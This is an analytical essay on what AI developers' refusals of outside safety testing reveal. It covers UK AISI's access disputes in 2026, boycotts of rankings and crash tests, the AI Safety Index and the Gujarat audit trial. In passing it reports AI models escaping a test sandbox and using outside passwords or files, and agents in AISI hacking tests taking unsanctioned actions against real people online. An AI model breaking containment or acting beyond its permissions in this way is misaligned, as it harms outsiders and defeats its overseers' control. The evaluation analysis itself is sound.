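A bar on half the developers makes hiding much more rewarding for the free ones, though it doesn't increase the number who hide, since fewer are free. Observers would value a developer with a score of 5 at 5 if it published and at 41 if it kept quiet. The bar also hurts the good developers it covers, because a developer with a score of 90 can't prove it and observers value it at 41.

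### When nobody minds

Each of these figures assumes that observers notice silence. If testing is free and open to all, but half of observers don't notice when a result is missing, those observers go on valuing a silent developer at 50. The rest value it at *t*/2. The threshold is then:

*t* = 0.5 × *t*/2 + 0.5 × 50, so *t* ≈ 33

A third of developers can now avoid a free test without losing by it.

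Observers may also notice silence but do little about it. Suppose testing again costs 10 points and everyone notices silence, but each point of reputation brings a developer only a fifth of a point in revenue, perhaps because customers care more about price. The developer at the threshold gains 0.2 × (*t* − *t*/2) in revenue by taking the test. Setting this equal to the cost of 10 gives *t* = 100, so no developer gains by being tested, however safe its model is.

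### How AISI got early access

AISI's access to unreleased models began with promises that had no legal force. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. The government founded the institute later that year and argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that regulation had to follow a better understanding of what advanced systems could do. AISI says that by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release.

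The US took a similar approach. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. That August the American institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn and OpenAI's o1 in December.

These arrangements let a developer refuse at any time. But AISI's requests became routine, so a refusal would be noticeable, which is one of the conditions that make silence informative.

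### The models withheld in September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. A week later, the Financial Times reported that the UK's AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations had received access. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times' story, says Anthropic had limited the model to vetted organisations in the US. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received only the older Mythos 5.

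Anthropic gave no reason. It had said at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

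LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the request a ban, whereas Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, describes a demand that US authorities review models first. The difference is small for pre-release testing. If US authorities finish on launch day, AISI can no longer test the model before release, even though nobody has forbidden it to.

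AISI could presumably still use the new models as a customer once they were on sale. But it often tests versions without the usual safeguards, which customers can't get.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had withdrawn its request. Butcher says in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that this restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. AISI's later work is better evidence than these reports that access resumed.

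| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not, after the White House's request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not, after the White House's request |
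| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November | Yes, AISI tested their shared underlying model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes, according to OpenAI |

The entry for Mythos 5.2 comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.2 Astra comes from TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. So by December 2026, AISI was again testing the most powerful models from both companies that had withheld some in September.

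Google's position is less clear. By 26 October, AISI had published no post devoted to a Gemini model, though it announced a deeper partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI may have tested Google's models without publishing the results, so the absence of a post isn't evidence that Google refused.

### Was Anthropic hiding something?

Minval Politika reports that, at the time of the refusal over Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. A damaging report from a respected government institute could have been expensive for the company.

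But hiding a fault doesn't explain the pattern of access well. A company doing that would want to keep the model from every competent evaluator, and Anthropic gave it to American ones. Anthropic might have expected them to be more discreet than AISI, which publishes many of its findings. That would be a form of shopping for evaluators, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also limited the model's customers to the US.

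Anthropic's later figures also make a cover-up less likely. It tested models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic submitted Mythos 5.2 to AISI and not Mythos 5.1, which did worse, but AISI had also tested Mythos 5, the worst of the three. These are Anthropic's own results on one kind of misconduct, so they can't rule out some other fault in Mythos 5.1.

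A political explanation fits better. On 12 June, after a dispute over a possible jailbreak, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Anthropic cut off every customer because blocking only foreign nationals would have been difficult. A company that had lost its main product for weeks would have good reason to be careful about giving the next version to a foreign government.

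Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Minval Politika says this was unconfirmed in September. After the reversal in October, both LBC and Butcher reported as fact that Anthropic had withheld it because of an American request. But the request Politico described concerned models launched three weeks after Mythos 5.1. If the unnamed official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model is accurate, the policy would have covered Mythos 5.1 too.

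That claim has to be reconciled with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same few weeks. US authorities may have finished with Astra first, or may have applied the policy mainly to Anthropic, whose models they had already restricted. Anthropic may also have expected a request and acted before receiving one. In each case, the refusal would show more about Anthropic's relations with Washington than about Mythos 5.1.

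A developer may also decline for security reasons. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It ran the test 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 runs. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could reasonably hesitate to give a more capable model to a tester whose test environment had just failed. At the start of October, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

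Still, no report suggests that Anthropic gave this as its reason. It would have been a strange reason, because Anthropic's models had recently broken into other organisations during the company's own tests. OpenAI's models had also been involved in AISI's incident, but OpenAI kept working with the institute.

Developers also don't seem to have been punishing AISI for bad news. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had misbehaved, and it still tested Anthropic's November release. Two cases can't show that a harsh report never ends an evaluator's access, but they are encouraging for evaluators who worry that it will.

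### Did anyone penalise the refusal?

People learned of the missing test only a week after the launch, from a Financial Times story. The information apparently came from officials, since neither Anthropic nor AISI had announced it. Without that story, most readers would not have known there was a missing test to interpret.

The penalty for refusing was slight. British officials were alarmed, and the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, but in public it praised its collaboration with Anthropic. The government had little choice, because its institute needs developers' permission to test their models and can't easily punish them for refusing.

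Britain focused on persuading Washington. AI minister Kanishka Narayan lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping to bring it about. This approach made sense if Washington was the obstacle, and it suggests that ministers didn't attribute the refusal to a problem with Mythos 5.1.

The British worry went beyond one model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear that only the US government would review frontier AI. Losing AISI's tests would have practical effects because they inform British security advice. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that AISI's results on two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, had led the National Cyber Security Centre to urge British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

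The US government could reasonably answer that its own agency should learn about a dangerous ability in an American company's model before a foreign agency does. But giving the US agency early access doesn't require delaying British access, unless sharing the model would itself create a risk. The US and British institutes tested models jointly in 2024 and published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

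Asked how long the restored access would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. He was still confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

In the disclosure model, the White House's request raised the share of developers that observers should think had no choice. An observer who thought in early September that a tenth of developers were barred would value a silent developer at 24. If Politico's report raised that estimate to half, the value would rise to 41. An American developer with a bad model could then have kept it from AISI and let people blame Washington. There is no sign that any did, but readers would have found it very hard to tell.

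### Why did Washington exempt open-weight models?

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government tests of advanced models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government may get access to certain models up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 working days, compared with the four working days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

Officials told the leading companies on 4 August that the tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would be exempt, including those of Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

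The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role" to play. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. The industrial argument is coherent, because Chinese open models now compete with the best American products and a test before release could slow American developers down. The argument about obsolescence is weaker, because it applies to fixed legal rules, whereas these tests are voluntary and officials can change them at any time. It would also justify exempting closed models as much as open ones.

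Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open-weight models help make AI more secure. Outsiders can examine them more thoroughly than closed models. In July AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, a model released that month by the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its hacking abilities trailed those of leading closed American models. Under the exemption, both governments can still test open models, but they lose the chance to do so before release.

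But that chance is especially valuable for an open model, because its developer can't withdraw the model after release. Safeguards built into open models also may not last. AISI found that filtering dangerous material out of open protein models' training data worked, but that further training could undo the effect. It also found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Under the American framework, an ability worrying enough to justify testing a closed model in January could therefore be available by August in an open model that no government had tested before release.

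Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. The exemption was a setback for him, and his company has a commercial interest in the question because it sells closed models that compete with free ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he again proposed compulsory testing at the end of November, with regulators able to block releases. Xinhua notes that officials might still review an exempt model later if its abilities improved sharply.

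The framework also doesn't make clear which closed models qualify. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that developers and the White House could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, but SpaceX and Meta might not. Executives said skipping a voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem.

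That risk is the penalty the disclosure model requires, but it works mainly between companies and officials. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). A customer who can't find out which models officials asked to test has no good way to tell whether an untested model's developer refused, was exempt, or had a model that fell just below a secret threshold.

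### Developers with no testing agreement

AISI's posts describe collaborations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but none with Meta, SpaceX or any Chinese developer. AISI may have agreements it hasn't announced. Even if it has none with these companies, that doesn't show they refused, because AISI may never have invited them.

A Chinese developer would also find it politically difficult to accept an invitation. In July the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Moonshot would be unlikely to give a US agency an unreleased model after that accusation, and observers could infer almost nothing about the model's safety from its reluctance.

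Outside testers can download an open-weight model, so they don't need to interpret its developer's reluctance to be tested. AISI and CAISI belong to governments with an interest in how Chinese AI compares with American AI, but other researchers can rerun their tests on the same weights. If a model is closed and its developer has no testing agreement, outsiders get only the access a customer has.

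Evaluators who download Kimi K3 still learn nothing about Moonshot's internal practices. A refusal to let outsiders examine those practices could be informative if Moonshot's competitors accepted such examinations and there were no simpler political explanation. At present, a refusal would not distinguish Moonshot from most developers in any country, since only a few have admitted embedded evaluators.

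### Which refusals are evidence about the model?

Observers learn most about a model from a refusal when the developer was free to accept, the burden was small, and comparable developers accepted. They can also learn from whom the developer refused and what it offered instead.

| What observers see | Likeliest explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses every outside evaluator while similar companies accept | The model or the company's practices would do badly | Proof of a legal bar or an unusual cost |
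| A developer accepts only evaluators whose reports it can block | It fears what they might publish | It gives another evaluator full publication rights |
| A developer accepts evaluators from one country only | Politics | The foreign evaluators it refused are also the strictest |
| A small developer refuses a long test but accepts a short one | Cost | It still refuses when someone else pays |
| A developer refuses to send its weights but offers a secure room | Security | The room's rules prevent evaluators from reporting what they find |
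| A developer is exempt or has had no invitation | Nothing about the model | It later turns down a direct request |

On this basis, Anthropic's withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June was plainly political, because Lutnick's order came first and outsiders know what it required. The withholding of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna was probably political too, given the reported request, which covered two rival companies at once. The case of Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Politics is the best explanation, but the evidence for it is a pattern of access and later press reports, and Anthropic has never confirmed it.

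Evaluators can learn more from a refusal by removing possible excuses. If an institute offers to pay for the engineers' time and the developer still refuses, cost was probably not the reason. If the developer says it fears leaks, the institute can offer to work on the developer's own machines. In the example where testing costs 10 points, only the very worst developers would have a reason to stay silent if the institute covered the whole cost.

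Governments can remove the political excuse by publishing their requests. Suppose Washington bars half of all developers from outside testing and names them. Observers would value each named developer at 50, the average, because its silence gives them no information. They could no longer mistake the others for barred developers, so any unnamed developer worth more than zero would gain by taking a free test. The value observers assign to a developer that stays silent without explanation would fall from 41 to 0. Washington would only need to publish the developers' names and the dates when each restriction began and ended, not its security reasons.

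## Do boycotts weaken an evaluation scheme?

The refusals over AISI involved one or two developers at a time. In a boycott, several organisations stay out of an evaluation scheme together, usually in protest at how it works. This can harm the scheme in three ways. It loses coverage, so the evaluator knows less about the boycotting organisations. Its results become biased if those organisations differ from the ones that take part. And it can lose acceptance if people decide that the evaluator shouldn't be judging anyone.

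### Who leaves, and how many

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If everyone takes part, the average is 50. If every developer below 40 stays out, the scheme covers 40% fewer developers and the published average rises to 70, halfway between 40 and 100. A developer that scores 70 then looks average, although it is safer than 70% of all developers.

If the developers scoring above 60 leave instead, the scheme loses the same share of its coverage and the average falls to 30. But if the evaluator's main job is to find developers below 20, it still finds all of them. If the worst developers boycott, it finds none of them, and the public loses the information it most needs.

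A boycott by the best-regarded does more damage to acceptance. When a weak performer leaves, people suspect that it is avoiding a bad mark, whereas a top performer gives up a good one, so its complaint is harder to dismiss. It also gives others somewhere to hide. Suppose the top fifth leave in protest, and observers can't tell them from developers with something to conceal. By the same reasoning as for developers whom a government bars from testing, a developer at the threshold *t* gains nothing by taking part when:

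(20 × 90 + *t* × *t*/2) / (20 + *t*) = *t*, so *t* ≈ 43

Any developer below 43 could join the boycott and seem safer than it is.

An evaluator can let readers put limits on the bias by publishing how many stayed out. If the participants average 70 out of 100 and 40% stayed out, the true average lies between 42, if every absentee would have scored 0, and 82, if every absentee would have scored 100. Public information about the absentees can narrow this wide range.

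### The law schools that left a ranking

On 16 November 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would no longer take part in the U.S. News & World Report law school ranking. Yale had come first in every edition, according to ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings*. Harvard followed within hours. Above the Law's *With Law Schools Dropping Like Flies From Its Ranking* reported that twelve of the top 14 schools eventually left, all except Chicago and Cornell.

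TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* counted 42 boycotting schools by 10 February 2023, a little over a fifth of the nearly 200 in the ranking. Lower-ranked schools were more reluctant to leave. The boycott included 86% of the top 14 but only about 16% of the rest. Bloomberg Government's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger* quotes Sarah Zearfoss, a senior assistant dean at Michigan, as saying that the boycott "had to start with Yale" because Yale was so entrenched in first place.

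Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the ranking discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers, offering need-based aid and admitting working-class students. ABA Journal's *Which law schools are now boycotting US News rankings?* gives more detailed criticisms from another dean, Russell Korobkin. He said the ranking used unadjusted grade averages, which penalised applicants from degree courses with strict marking, and relied on reputation surveys of lawyers, judges and professors who could not know nearly 200 schools in detail. He added that it rewarded schools for spending more and passing the cost on to students, whether or not the spending was worthwhile.

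According to Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*, U.S. News executive chairman Eric Gertler suggested a less noble motive, that top schools wanted freedom to admit students with lower grades and test scores if the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action. Even if he was right, the schools' criticisms could still be sound. Cornell's dean, who had no boycott to justify because he continued to supply data, also acknowledged some of the problems.

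U.S. News went on ranking the schools that had left. It produced most of the figures itself or took them from public sources. Spivey Consulting's *Answering U.S. News Law School Rankings Withdrawal Questions from 11/16/2022* (2022) pointed out that spending per student, which made up 10% of the ranking, was an exception because only the schools could provide it. U.S. News could have estimated the missing figures, but then it would have been comparing estimates for the schools that left with real data for the schools that stayed.

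U.S. News chose a better solution in January 2023, when it announced that it would rank every school on data that the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, already required them to publish. Schools that answered its survey would get more detailed profiles, according to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*. U.S. News also gave less weight to the reputation surveys and dropped spending per student, two of the things Korobkin had criticised. The concessions didn't immediately end the boycott. In an ABA Journal poll that month, which TaxProf Blog reproduced, 25 of the 110 schools that replied still planned to withhold the survey and another 22 were undecided.

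The U.S. News ranking survived the boycott, and Yale shared first place with Stanford in the next edition. If the schools wanted to escape the ranking, the boycott failed, but it helped change the method. The change also made U.S. News less vulnerable to another boycott, because the ranking no longer needed any data that a school could withhold.

### Crash tests that car makers couldn't avoid

Unlike the law schools, car makers could not withhold data. Euro NCAP, a crash-testing programme supported by European governments and motoring organisations, published its first results in February 1997. Of the seven small cars it had tested, none earned four stars, and the Rover 100 earned only one. Manufacturers attacked the tests as too severe and claimed that no car could earn four stars.

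Despite their hostility, car makers couldn't keep their cars out of Euro NCAP's tests, because the testers could buy them from dealers. Euro NCAP carried on testing, and in July 1997 the Volvo S40 earned four stars. That disproved the manufacturers' main complaint in about five months. Car makers later advertised their stars and designed new models to earn them.

A strict test is easier to defend once someone has passed it, so it matters a good deal that Volvo, a competitor, disproved the other carmakers' claim that four stars were impossible. If Euro NCAP had only insisted that four stars were possible, buyers would have had to choose between its word and the industry's.

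### Tests and reviews that need cooperation

In May 2010, two unions representing teachers and head teachers in England boycotted the national English and maths tests for 11-year-olds. They argued that the tests, and the league tables based on them, narrowed what schools taught. About a quarter of primary schools did not hold the tests. Ministers couldn't test pupils at those schools without the schools' cooperation, though teachers' own assessments provided some of the missing information.

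Head teachers had a reason to join the boycott that had little to do with how their pupils would have done, so it probably biased the national average less than a boycott by weak schools would have. Local comparisons were less reliable because participation varied widely between areas. Parents whose school boycotted the tests had no results for it that year.

The government published the results it had and commissioned an independent review under Lord Bew. After he reported in 2011, ministers kept the tests but replaced the externally marked writing test with assessment by teachers. The national tests continued the following year without another boycott on that scale. Like the law schools, the boycotters won changes to the scheme but did not end it.

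The Universal Periodic Review depends even more on cooperation. Under this procedure, which began in 2008, the UN's member states take turns examining one another's human rights records. All took part in the first round. In January 2013 Israel became the first state to miss its review. The Human Rights Council, which runs the reviews, postponed the session and urged Israel to return, and Israel attended in October. The United States missed its review in November 2025, and the Council postponed that one too.

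One absentee among 193 states is about half of 1%, so the loss of coverage was tiny. But the review's main claim to fairness is that every state goes through it. If a powerful state can stay away without consequences, a smaller one has good reason to ask why it should attend. The Council could have preserved coverage by going ahead with the material that UN bodies and outside groups submit about each state. But it most wanted governments to answer questions from their peers, and they can't do that if they are absent.

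| Scheme | Share that stayed out | Could the evaluator continue without consent? | What absence cost | What happened to the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. News law school ranking | A little over a fifth, including 12 of the top 14 | Yes, with public data | A less detailed profile | It changed its method and continued |
| Euro NCAP crash tests | Effectively none | Yes, by buying cars | Nothing, since absence was impossible | Car makers came to use its stars in advertising |
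| Tests for 11-year-olds in England | About a quarter of schools | No, apart from teachers' assessments | Little for a school that joined the boycott | It changed the writing test and continued |
| Universal Periodic Review | One of 193 states on each occasion | Only on paper | Diplomatic pressure | It postponed the reviews and continued |

None of the four schemes collapsed, but that doesn't show that boycotts are harmless. All four are well known and have strong backers, and a scheme that ended in its first year because of a boycott would be much harder to find.

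The cases suggest that a scheme is more resilient if its evaluator can test without consent, because a boycott then doesn't reduce its coverage. If customers or regulators use the results, an organisation can't make them irrelevant by leaving. Weak performers have less reason to join a boycott if absence has consequences. If the boycotters' complaint is sound, fixing the fault will often win more acceptance than punishing them. Euro NCAP could ignore the manufacturers' claim about four stars because it was wrong, but U.S. News couldn't so easily ignore criticism that even a dean who stayed accepted in part.

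### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, publishes grades for AI developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts grade it.

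Most of the evidence comes from public sources, such as model documentation, research papers, news reports and safety benchmark scores. To fill the gaps, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April. The new questions were about whether each outside evaluator had financial or governance ties to the company. Staff gave the panel everything they had gathered by 3 June.

Each expert then gave every company a letter grade in the areas the expert knew best. Experts could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores to get the final score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. It kept individual experts' grades confidential.

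Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

| Company | Answered in 2026? | Score | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D | D- |
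| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | Not included | F |

This case shows how missing participants could bias a result, though it is not an organised boycott, since there is no sign that the four companies acted together. The nine companies average 1.27, a D on the institute's scale. If the institute had graded only the five that answered, the average would have been 1.83, a C-. It avoided most of the bias in the invented example because it grades companies from public evidence whether or not they answer.

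### What does silence cost a company?

The direct penalty for not answering the survey is small. Answering is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing area. If every expert had weighted the ten equally, getting an A instead of an F for answering would raise the final score by 4/60 of a point, or about 0.07. The extra 0.07 would have raised xAI from an F to a D-, but left it in seventh place.

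A company that skips the survey can lose more indirectly, because its answers would also be evidence for other indicators. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but a company with a private policy can give the panel something to grade by describing it in the survey. Answering doesn't help much, though, if the company has little to report. In the area that covers whistleblowing, Z.ai answered and got an F, while Alibaba Cloud didn't answer and got a D-.

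Changes in the rankings since December suggest that answering the survey may help a company's position. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta was then the only American company in the index that had not answered. Meta answered in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI did not answer for the first time and fell from fourth to seventh. But Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, and the panel criticised xAI for serious gaps in its tests and for its chatbot Grok's reported mass production of sexual images of children, so it is impossible to tell how much of either change came from the survey.

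The experts also disagreed about what missing evidence meant. When judging how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral govern themselves, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. All three companies got an F for governance. The grading guide defined an F as having no credible accountability framework, so a company that has not described its safeguards can get the same F as one that has none. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

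The institute tried to reduce the problem for Chinese companies by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation. These companies make fewer voluntary safety pledges, which the institute suggested may partly reflect how China's government regulates them. The summary was a sensible precaution, since an evaluator who expects every company to publish the kinds of documents American companies do could mistake a difference in custom for a difference in safety.

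### Does the index reward safety or paperwork?

Critics have long worried that such indexes favour companies that write a lot about themselves. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open AI models, made this objection to a different scheme, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 received half the available points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", but EleutherAI argued that OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it made the model and that researchers would have given it zero.

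The objection is stronger against a safety index than against a transparency index, because a transparency index is meant to measure disclosure. In the AI Safety Index, only four of the 37 indicators are scores from tests of models. Many of the others depend on what companies publish or tell the institute, which says it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that describes its safety practices well could therefore score higher than a more careful company that discloses little.

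Still, disclosure alone doesn't explain the results. Anthropic got a B+ for Information Sharing but only a D+ for its preparations against existential risks. A rough calculation from the published letter grades shows that removing Information Sharing would leave the ranking unchanged, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be too close to separate. Despite its silence, Alibaba Cloud did better on outside benchmarks than the experts had expected and got the same grade for current harms as Z.ai. These checks show that the leading companies didn't get ahead through openness in one area, but they don't fully answer the objection, because published documents influence the other areas too.

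Mistral objects on other grounds. It told AFP that the index does not suit its approach of developing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It may have a point about some indicators. For example, one concerns whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which a company can hardly do once people have their own copies. However, Mistral signed a commitment at the 2024 Seoul AI summit that included publishing a safety framework, and it had not published one. That failure has nothing to do with its models being open. Z.ai also releases open models, and it answered the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

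Companies could more reasonably object to the institute's own politics. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Another concerns the company's stance on safety laws. A company can reasonably oppose a particular law or the proposed ban and still test its models well. Dropping the endorsement indicator would lose very little information and remove an easy reason to reject the index.

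### Where the comparisons fail

The Euro NCAP case is the most encouraging for AI evaluators, but also the easiest to misuse. Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it. Evaluators can buy access to a public AI model, but not to a model before release or to the records of how a company handled a warning. A developer can also change a model after the test, whereas a car in a showroom stays the same. Some models may also detect that they are being tested.

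U.S. News could rank the law schools without their answers because their accreditor already made them publish comparable data. AI developers publish much less, and each chooses its own format. If every company ignored the survey, the Future of Life Institute could still produce grades, but it would know less about what happens inside the companies. OpenAI, for example, was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It admitted that testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", which outsiders could not have learned by querying the model.

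The English school tests could lose a quarter of schools and still yield a usable national average, because thousands of schools remained. The AI index covers only nine companies, so data from similar companies can't make up for the loss of one. If the missing company has the most capable model, an accurate average of the other eight is not much use.

AI companies also lose less by not taking part than law schools or car makers do. A law school depends on applicants, many of whom read rankings, and a car maker wants a good star rating for its advertising. The Future of Life Institute aims to put reputational pressure on AI companies, but its grades have no legal force, so an F doesn't stop xAI from releasing a model. Companies that buy AI may care more about price and performance.

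A boycott by the best-regarded companies would therefore be more dangerous for the index than the present silence. Mistral came last, so its criticism looks self-serving even where it is partly right. If Anthropic, which has the highest score, announced that it would stop answering because the index rewards the wrong things, other companies would find it easier to stop too, as other schools did after Yale stopped. The institute could prepare for that by grading what it can verify separately from what companies merely disclose, and by marking an indicator "no evidence" instead of counting the gap toward an F. Companies would then have fewer good reasons to boycott, and readers could see what each one had declined to answer.

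## Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

An outside group can grade AI companies from public documents, but a closer examination takes skilled people, and someone has to choose and pay them. The best evidence on how much it matters who does so comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed how plants there got their pollution auditors, then measured the effect on the auditors' reports and on pollution.

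### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

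Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. Many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. In 2009 the researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four features:

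- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

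The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Plants that chose their auditors | Plants with assigned auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit in the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
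| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. So the false reports can't all have come from a few dishonest firms that the new system happened to exclude.

Average pollution at the plants with assigned auditors fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on the most extreme violations. It issued a closure warning or disconnected utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but under 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants,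 and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

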